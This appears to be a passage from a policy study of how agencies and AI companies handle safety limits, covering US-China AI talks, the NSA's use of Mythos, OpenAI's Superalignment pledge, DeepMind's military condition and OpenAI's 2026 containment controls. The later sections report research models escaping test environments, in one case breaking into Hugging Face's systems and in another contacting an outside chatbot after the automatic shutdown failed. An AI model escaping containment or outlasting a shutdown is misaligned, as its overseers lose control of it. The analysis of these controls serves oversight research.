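The ban on Claude worked best where the military could replace it with another model. The NSA thought it had no good substitute for Mythos, and it got an exemption. A future safety limit on models that can break into computer networks, whichever company made them, would restrict the work the NSA values most. The NSA could again ask for an exemption, this time to use the models to protect American networks, and the White House would find it hard to tell from outside whether the agency was using them only for defense.

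Such an exemption would weaken a safety limit more than it weakened the ban. Hegseth could still punish Anthropic while the NSA used Mythos, but a limit on hacking models would lose much of its effect if one of their heaviest users were exempt. Trump has already discussed military AI with Xi Jinping in China, and if the two countries agreed to such a limit, Chinese intelligence services could demand the same exemption.

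The argument about unilateral disarmament would be weaker if China accepted the same limit and the United States could verify China's compliance. Some of the evidence would come from the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications. A president would then depend on the NSA for advice about whether China was complying, while the NSA had an interest in keeping its own models. Carter was in a similar position when he depended on the weapons laboratories for advice about nuclear testing.

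The NSA's success in keeping Mythos does not prove that it would defeat a safety limit the president wanted. Trump had banned Anthropic because of a quarrel over its terms, not because he thought Mythos was too dangerous to use, so he gave up little by letting the NSA keep it. A president who thought the model was too dangerous would have a stronger reason to refuse, and the restrictions in June suggest that the White House could enforce its decision on at least part of the agency.

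## US-China understandings on AI and the agencies needed to carry them out

Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both reached understandings on AI with China's president, Xi Jinping. Since 2024 the two countries have agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks on the risks of AI, and to warn each other about serious incidents. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi also wanted a human involved in every major military operation. None of these understandings is a treaty, so the Senate does not vote on them and the Joint Chiefs cannot block them by withholding an endorsement. But armed forces, intelligence agencies and model testers would still have to carry them out.

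### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House announced the talks on 13 May, and China's foreign ministry published an account two days later. The meeting produced no specific commitment. A technology director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation.

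On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, calls the affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

The statement required little change from the Pentagon, which had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in any decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. It also allowed AI to analyse warnings of an attack, so a president could make the final decision and still act on a computer's mistake. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants the two governments to work out more detailed rules because he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. His views appear in the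 May 2026 newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The Geneva talks lapsed after Biden left office in January 2025. The Asia Society says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the talks, rather than institutions that could test AI models or had authority over them. But the change of president may be enough to explain it, since the new president had his own China policy and had just replaced most of the Americans involved.

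### Three summits in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. The US government issued no matching statement at first, and most of what the public learned about American aims came from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. He said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

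They began about four months later. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said officials held the first session during trade negotiations in the United States. Xi came to Washington for a second summit in late September, and this time both governments published the result. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), closely matches the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by the end of November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

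The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which Trump prefers because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list still called it AI. The name itself is unimportant, but the mismatch is a reason for caution when only one government describes what both have accepted.

That caution applies to the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither this account nor the fuller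 Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), mentions a military commitment. The Chinese-language version adds only that Trump proposed cooperation on superintelligence, along with farm products and energy.

| Meeting | Commitment | Who announced it | Did both governments publish it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None beyond holding talks | Both governments | Yes | The Lima statement, but no second session |
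| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Yes | No formal talks on AI risks until 2026 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Open a government dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry, and Bessent in public remarks | Only China at first | First session in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Yes | Further discussion in Shenzhen |
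| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Involve humans in major military action | Bessent, on television | Apparently neither | No public explanation of how it will work by late November |

Bessent first said that under the Shenzhen commitment, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he gave a much narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an air campaign and software then picked 500 targets and sent drones to strike them, the operation would satisfy the narrower version because a human launched it, although nobody took part in choosing the targets. Even if an officer had to approve the targets, approving all 500 in an hour would leave about seven seconds for each.

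If Trump and Xi meant the narrower version, the Pentagon has little reason to fight it, because it could probably comply without changing Directive 3000.09, its existing rule on autonomous weapons. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

### Expertise without authority

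The Asia Society argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are often not the people who can make decisions about them. So when presidents endorse talks, diplomats can meet, but no agency can turn a general promise into a threshold, a test and a binding rule.

| Task | United States | China |
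|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | CAISI, and Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Control companies' models | No agency licenses releases, but the Commerce Department controls exports | The Cyberspace Administration clears generative AI services |
| Use AI for war and intelligence | The Pentagon, including the NSA, and other intelligence agencies | The People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security |
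| Negotiate | The National Security Council and State Department in 2024, the Treasury in 2026 | The foreign ministry in 2024, trade officials in September 2026 |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is a small body in the Commerce Department. It has more people who can evaluate frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it test their models, but these agreements are voluntary and CAISI can only make recommendations. Chinese officials would also find it an awkward partner because it assesses Chinese companies' models, and some of those assessments are politicised.

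The Energy Department has a narrower strength, which is testing whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have run these tests on Anthropic's models in a top secret facility since April 2024. The Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological risks might be the easiest subject for technical exchanges with China, since neither government wants weapons knowledge to spread. Hacking is harder to discuss because each side uses it against the other.

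The proposed channel for AI incidents would need several of these agencies at once. If China reported that an AI agent had escaped its operators and was attacking foreign power stations, Bessent's small staff could receive the message but not judge it. CAISI might know whether a model could behave that way, and the NSA might know whether Chinese intelligence was behind the attack. Another agency would have to warn the power companies, and the Pentagon might be preparing to respond. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, warns that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would tell the other.

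### China's foreign ministry and the security services

China's foreign ministry represents the country in international discussions of AI, but the Asia Society says it lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the organisations that matter at home. These include the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, the police ministry and the army. The ministry relies heavily on outside technical experts, many of them at Tsinghua. Soviet diplomats had a similar problem in the SALT talks, when the General Staff kept details of Soviet weapons from them.

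In 2018 the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, set up rapid response groups in cities such as Shenzhen and Chongqing. The groups look for commercial technology that the military could use and connect the companies to military users. The Asia Society thinks this lets the military send its own assessments of frontier AI directly to the country's leadership.

The foreign ministry's weakness is a serious obstacle to detailed rules, which would need many rounds of bargaining with the army and the security services. It matters less for a simple order, because Xi chairs the Central Military Commission and does not need the ministry's help to tell the army to keep humans in charge. No evidence shows whether he has done so.

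China has no exact counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, is a network of universities and research institutes. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, so American officials would find it awkward to work with.

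China has an official list of AI dangers that could help the two sides choose topics. The list, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee revised in September 2025, covers hacking, nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of human control.

The divisions in Beijing may be partly deliberate. Xi has balanced the responsibilities of senior officials and has not put all of AI under one of them, according to the Asia Society. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over internet regulation and state security. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, oversees science and technology, and He Lifeng, another vice premier, runs the trade negotiations with Washington. This arrangement makes China slower to negotiate, but it also keeps any one official from controlling what Xi hears about AI, so he may not want to give it up.

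Chinese state media named Cai, He and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, among those who met Trump in Shenzhen, but no military officer. The list was incomplete, so officers may still have attended. The American official who announced a limit on military operations runs the Treasury and has no authority over the Pentagon.

Choosing the Treasury had practical advantages. Trump trusted Bessent to negotiate with China, and the trade talks already gave both countries a quick way to reach their leaders. But trade officials are poorly placed to settle military questions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the new Board of Trade, which also came out of the May summit, would leave out the hardest subjects, including AI and military technology. Officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, but there was no public sign that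 the two militaries took part.

### The contest over testing in Washington

American agencies spent much of 2026 competing over who should test frontier models. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon's ban. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Burns's removal was unrelated to China, but it meant that the main testing body lost its director three weeks before the Beijing summit.

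The White House dropped a draft order on AI in May, and on 2 June Trump signed an executive order that created the first government-wide system for testing frontier models in secret. National security agencies, working with CAISI, are to design a classified test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. A model that scores high enough counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages its developer to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but the developer can decline.

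The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office under Sean Cairncross, played a large part in drafting the order. The Asia Society says the office made a "major power play" to lead the government's work on frontier models. The office normally defends networks, which may explain why the order focuses on hacking and contains little about biological weapons or loss of control.

The NSA had more expertise and influence, and the Asia Society expected it to insist on a major role in testing models and in deciding how and when companies release them. The NSA's hacking work gives it an interest in seeing a powerful model early, whether or not the model is safe to release. It had already kept Anthropic's Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban.

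CAISI's supporters wanted it to have more money and a larger role in reviewing models, but in June administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the new order. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, also used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, fearing that someone abroad might get around the model's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was mainly interested in promoting American AI. Some companies disliked the secret tests, and critics feared that even a voluntary review would become a mandatory licence.

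The administration issued rules for the reviews in August. By then the national security agencies had gained a formal role in testing, while CAISI had lost a director and, for a time, its public reports. The Asia Society's account of what each office wanted relies partly on newspaper reports and its own judgement of the offices' interests. No public papers on this dispute are comparable to the SALT minutes, which record each agency arguing its case to President Ford.

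The outcome could make talks with China harder, even if no one intended that. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The United States can hardly share the classified hacking test, because it might reveal what American intelligence considers a dangerous capability. CAISI could still exchange unclassified methods if the White House let it.

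### Opposition, missing capacity or no instructions?

There is no good public evidence that any agency opposed these understandings. The Pentagon quarreled with Anthropic as a supplier, and the Pentagon's position on the Shenzhen commitment is unknown. The offices that fought over model testing wanted to control it, and none is known to have argued against talks with China.

American agencies took several hostile steps towards China around the Beijing summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists State Department sanctions on three Chinese satellite imagery firms, Treasury sanctions on oil refineries, and a Kratsios memo accusing Chinese groups of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale". Federal prosecutors also announced charges against an alleged Chinese agent two days before Trump landed. Ordinary rivalry between the countries is enough to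 explain these measures, without any plot to spoil the meeting. Bessent, who ran the Treasury, was himself promoting the AI talks.

A lack of capacity better explains the dialogue's slow start. In the spring of 2026, CAISI was changing directors, no American agency was clearly responsible for the subject, and China had no obvious counterpart to CAISI. The evidence is circumstantial, because neither government has said why the first session took four months to arrange. Bessent was also running trade negotiations and may have waited for the next round.

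Agency capacity explains much less about Shenzhen. An army can order officers to approve major operations without having experts in testing frontier models. It needs those experts later, to decide how much an officer must understand about a computer's recommendation and to check whether the system stays within its limits. The first step is an order, and neither government appears to have published one.

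The public evidence therefore best fits the third diagnosis, that the military agencies may never have received instructions to change anything. President Nixon's ban on biological weapons reached the Pentagon's laboratories in writing, but Shenzhen was followed by a television interview and a general remark by Xi. Secret orders may exist, and two weeks is a short time to draft new ones. This explanation will have to change if an order later becomes public and the military ignores it.

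Trump may also not want to instruct his agencies to act. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) likewise described Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. If Trump wants only a friendly statement with no new restrictions, the agreement will be weak even if no agency interferes. Xi's preferences are no easier to establish, since he can call for human control in public without telling foreigners what his army is building.

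### Mistrust between the two countries

Another explanation is that the main obstacle is rivalry between the two governments. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the Beijing summit that strategic competition had not changed and that future meetings would manage tensions rather than resolve the main conflicts. Even the Asia Society, which stresses bureaucracy, calls mistrust and competition "fundamental". It argues that little may happen even when leaders are willing, because capacity is missing.

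American policy in November fits the mistrust explanation. Three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. He may be right, because both countries would benefit from avoiding an accidental war, but each still has to trust the other to comply.

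Chinese experts have their own suspicions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not let the United States define the rules alone. Some Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it. In Washington, requests for access can look like attempts to obtain American technology. A stronger CAISI could send more experts to the meetings, but this would not remove the problem, because those experts might still have to refuse such requests.

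The Cold War shows that rivals can reach an agreement despite mistrust. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I while aiming thousands of warheads at each other, partly because satellites could count missile launchers. The Shenzhen commitment is much harder to verify. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software change could remove the approval step overnight. A military that keeps a human involved may be slower in battle, and it cannot be sure that its rival does the same. This gives both militaries a reason to oppose strict rules, even if every agency involved is competent.

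Mistrust therefore better explains why the leaders have promised so little. Missing capacity may help explain why the dialogue started late, and the apparent lack of orders explains why the Shenzhen commitment has had no visible effect. These causes also reinforce one another. Governments that expect little cooperation have less reason to build the offices it would need, and fear of revealing secrets helped move the new American test into classified channels.

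According to the Chinese list from September, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis prevention and communication "as soon as possible". That entry does not mention AI, but the militaries would have to settle the terms themselves, so a long delay would be a more direct sign of military reluctance than anything in the public record of the AI talks.

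## Safety promises and rival divisions inside AI companies

A president who wants to limit AI has to work through armed services and agencies funded by Congress and staffed by career officials who will outlast him. The chief executive of an AI company has more direct control and can move researchers to another team, reassign their computer chips or stop a training run without a legislature's approval. In August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from a test environment, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and shifted resources towards safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

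This control makes it harder to blame a division for a broken promise. Kennedy may not have known that the Navy had left its ships where they were. A chief executive can also miss what his managers are doing, but he can overrule them once he finds out. If he doesn't, he probably agrees with them or cares more about something else. His power has limits, though. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned only after the staff rebelled.

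### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to find a way of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, which for AI comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs.

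OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety work was smaller than it sounds, because the words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, however many chips it bought later. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, that amount would be 2.5 percent of the total by July 2026. OpenAI also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count other groups' work toward the promise.

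The announcement also gave no schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned how the figure would be calculated. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023, the first reading would give the team 2,000 of them throughout, and the second would give it 500. The third might give it 100 until July 2026 and then 1,700, and nobody could have proved before then that OpenAI was breaking its promise.

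The vague wording gave the team little to support its case when its managers said no. There is no evidence that OpenAI was vague on purpose, as the leaders Allison describes often were.

### Who turned the team down

OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings. About six people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers routinely rejected its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

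The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. One source said the shortage of chips held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He did not accuse a rival division of taking that compute. OODAloop, a news site, quotes him as saying he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities" for quite some time. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which was less than eleven months old and had about 25 people left, and moved them to other work.

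Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They said the company would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. In Kahn's account, they did not say whether the team had received its computing power. Their emphasis on testing may explain the refusals, because OpenAI had set up Superalignment to work on future models. If its leaders had come to favor testing current models, they had less reason to give the team chips.

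Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then publicly regretted it. Sutskever never came back to work, and he had been the only team member with enough influence to win budget arguments. This account fits Allison's Model III. But another source said the team had been short of chips from the start, when Sutskever was still chief scientist and on good terms with the company. If so, losing him made an existing problem worse.

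All of these people spoke anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs and some because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision and was embarrassed by it. The anonymous sources agreed with one another on the main point and with what Leike said under his own name, though people who have just lost an internal dispute may exaggerate. Their account is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI did not give the team what it had led people to expect, but weaker evidence of a formal breach, given how little the wording required in the first year.

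### Did product teams take the chips?

Leike's remark about "shiny products" is the best-known evidence that product teams competed with safety research, but it is a general complaint about priorities. Nobody has published the quarterly budgets, and no named product manager is on record as asking for Superalignment's share. It is also not known where the chips went. Some may have served ChatGPT's customers, and others may have been used to train the next model, in which case Superalignment lost them to another research group. McGrew, who delivered the bad news, was in charge of research rather than sales.

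Demand for products can use up a company's computing capacity. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model had strained its computing supply, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. This is direct evidence of a shortage, but it came two years later, and this time the company turned away customers.

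OpenAI weakened the pledge through its quarterly budgets. Senior executives under Altman did this, not a division hiding its actions from him. No public document shows that he approved each refusal, but he would have had to be unusually badly informed not to know about a dispute that one of the team's two leaders had been having with "leadership" for months. The most likely explanation is therefore that OpenAI's top management considered other goals more important than the pledge.

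### DeepMind's condition

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly insisted that Google never use their technology for military purposes, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described this condition in interviews soon afterwards. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition was a binding clause or an understanding between executives, or how it defined DeepMind's technology.

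Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI tools, was the Google division with the most to gain from military customers. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 The Intercept published leaked emails in which a member of Google's defence sales team expected the work to bring in $15 million at first and eventually perhaps $250 million a year. These emails are better evidence of a sales division's interest than anything in OpenAI's case.

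Google's sales staff lost that dispute. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training, so the cloud business could still sell them many services.

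In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four companies to share cloud work worth up to $9 billion. These contracts didn't necessarily break Google's 2018 principles, since militaries also need ordinary software for tasks such as email and payroll.

DeepMind's condition was harder to reconcile with these contracts, especially after April 2023, when Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory. The combined laboratory built Gemini, which Google Cloud sold to its customers. In 2014 Google could have kept DeepMind's work away from the military by leaving it in London, but by 2024 it would have had to remove its main AI model from the services it offered to military customers.

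DeepMind had seen the danger of losing its separate status. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused. Google's management made that decision, and the sales division did not need to be involved.

### The staff letter and the new principles

TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of its staff, had signed a letter dated 16 May. They asked their leaders to find out whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, to cut off any military access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. Google answered that it followed its AI principles and that the Israeli contract was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Employees told TIME that they had received no meaningful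 response.

Google employees' 2018 protest succeeded, but their 2024 protest failed. In 2018 they asked the company to give up one contract that had so far earned it little. In 2024 far fewer employees signed, and they asked Google to restrict a large and growing business.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of prohibited uses, which included weapons and surveillance, from its principles. The new version promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the change in a post. They cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. They also argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

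By the end of 2025, Google no longer had a public rule against weapons, and the Pentagon was offering Gemini to its staff as the first model on GenAI.mil, its internal AI service. Since Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of January 2026, a company that wanted to restore a condition like DeepMind's would have to persuade both the Pentagon and its own sales staff to accept it.

The order of events suggests that the sales division eroded the promise and top management then withdrew it. Keeping the condition meant giving up more revenue each year as Google Cloud's contracts grew, and the merger made it hard to say what the condition covered. Top management then dropped the public rule in 2025. No known memo shows a cloud executive asking for that change, and Pichai had shown in 2018 that he could refuse military work when he thought refusing was worth what Google would give up. Hassabis's signature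 on the post matters most, because he had asked for the condition in 2014 and eleven years later publicly argued for the policy that replaced the 2018 rule. He may have changed his mind about the world, as the post implies, or he may have lost the argument inside Google and accepted the result. Either way, management made the decision openly, and sales had given it a strong reason to do so.

### OpenAI's controls in 2026

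OpenAI's more recent measures rely less on promises about resources. They came after a research model broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for good results on tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

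On 20 September another research model found a gap in the network's filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

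OpenAI set out its new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them in detail. Models pass through three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards. OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access and monitors all their output during the research stage.

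The company also built a central system to halt research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The models also stop if Control Room itself fails.

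OpenAI has not published a list of who held each power before, so the middle column below is partly an inference from how the controls work.

| Control | Whose discretion it reduces | Who keeps the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | Research teams that want to continue their runs, and product teams waiting for the models | Top management, which decides when to stop and restart |
| Training without internet access | Researchers who would like their models to use live websites | Whoever sets the rules for the research network |
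| Control Room | Researchers, whose own programs no longer determine whether a job can stop | Whoever has authority to order a halt |
| Review before staff use | Research teams that want to share a new model with colleagues | Top management, with advice from safety reviewers |
| Review before public release | Product teams that want to launch on a certain date | Top management, with advice from safety reviewers |

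The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to act. In September the alert and its acknowledgement together took up to 18 minutes, so a halt ordered at that moment would have come almost 19 minutes after the escape, which is still much better than nearly three hours. The speed now depends mainly on the monitors and on whether the person on duty is willing to interrupt an expensive run that may turn out to be harmless.

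Control Room removes the most discretion from a division, because a research team cannot opt out by neglecting to write code. A team also could not easily ignore an order to stop, because the people who gave it can see for themselves whether the output has ended.

The reviews are weaker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, created a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff to recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under the November rules, the advisory group may examine decisions at each stage, but its approval is not required. A product manager would struggle to release a model early without a review, but the chief executive could still overrule the reviewers unless the board stopped him.

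OpenAI has been fairly open about how much the reviews still need to improve. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that companies should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal.

The controls also change how safety gets its computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for the new measures at 20 percent during development. This matches the 2023 figure by coincidence, and monitoring a model is different from researching how to control its successors. But every job must run with monitoring, whereas Superalignment had to request its chips each quarter and compete with everyone else for them.

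Altman and Brockman say the September pause had "a real competitive cost". Outsiders cannot check this, and the pauses may have done OpenAI little harm, since the company was short of computing power in September and chips not used for training may have been available to serve customers. The timing still favours their explanation. Both pauses followed serious escapes, the second immediately, and OpenAI threw away a training run it had already paid for. No research or product team is known to have resisted either pause. A two-week delay after an embarrassing accident is easier to accept than giving up a fifth of the company's chips for four years.

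### Limits shared between companies

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and OpenAI's leaders have begun to argue for joint limits. Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a pause with other companies. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, who had replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on capability limits for their models and not cross each limit until they could monitor the models well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that cost humanity control of its future, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

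They suggest perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower scores are better. A model that always narrowed the next word fragment to two equally likely choices would have a perplexity of 2. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in the score can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

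The measure has advantages for an agreement because OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019 and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. Pachocki also published the figures even though they show competitors where OpenAI stands.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. His main objection was that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. This would be displacement, as when the nuclear powers moved their tests underground after 1963.

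Kaplan gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from training after the stage that perplexity measures, so a limit set at that loss would have applied equally to both models.

Displacement would be especially easy inside a company, because a chief executive could move chips and researchers from the pretraining team to the reinforcement learning team at the next quarterly budget meeting. The limit would then hurt only the pretraining team, and the company as a whole might lose very little.

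Pachocki has a partial answer, because his proposal, as Kaplan describes it, would base limits on loss "and other measurements". Companies could add a cap on the computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, or tests of what the finished model can do. But each addition would be harder to define than loss, which is already hard to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own private code, and the same model would score better on repetitive code. Kaplan favours bringing in outside evaluators. As OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic would have its own reasons to dislike a measure that OpenAI chose, but the example of GPT-4o and o1 is valid whatever Kaplan's motives.

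Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. The law may be another obstacle, since chatbot subscribers have already sued several AI companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down. A reluctant division did not cause any of these gaps. Altman could name the level of loss at which OpenAI would stop, but he had not done so by early December.

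## How much bureaucratic opposition explains

Agencies or company divisions resisted a limit in most of the nuclear, biological and AI cases, but their resistance was rarely the only plausible cause of the outcome.

| Case | What the leader endorsed | Who resisted | Mechanism | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, Eisenhower, 1954–60 | A moratorium, then a ban on larger tests | AEC and Pentagon | Blocking, until 1958 | Nearly three years without tests, no treaty | The U-2 affair, and the difficulty of detecting underground tests |
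| Test ban, Kennedy, 1961–63 | A ban on all tests | Joint Chiefs and weapons laboratories | Withheld endorsement, price of support, displacement | A limited treaty, with testing moved underground | Moscow would accept no more than three inspections |
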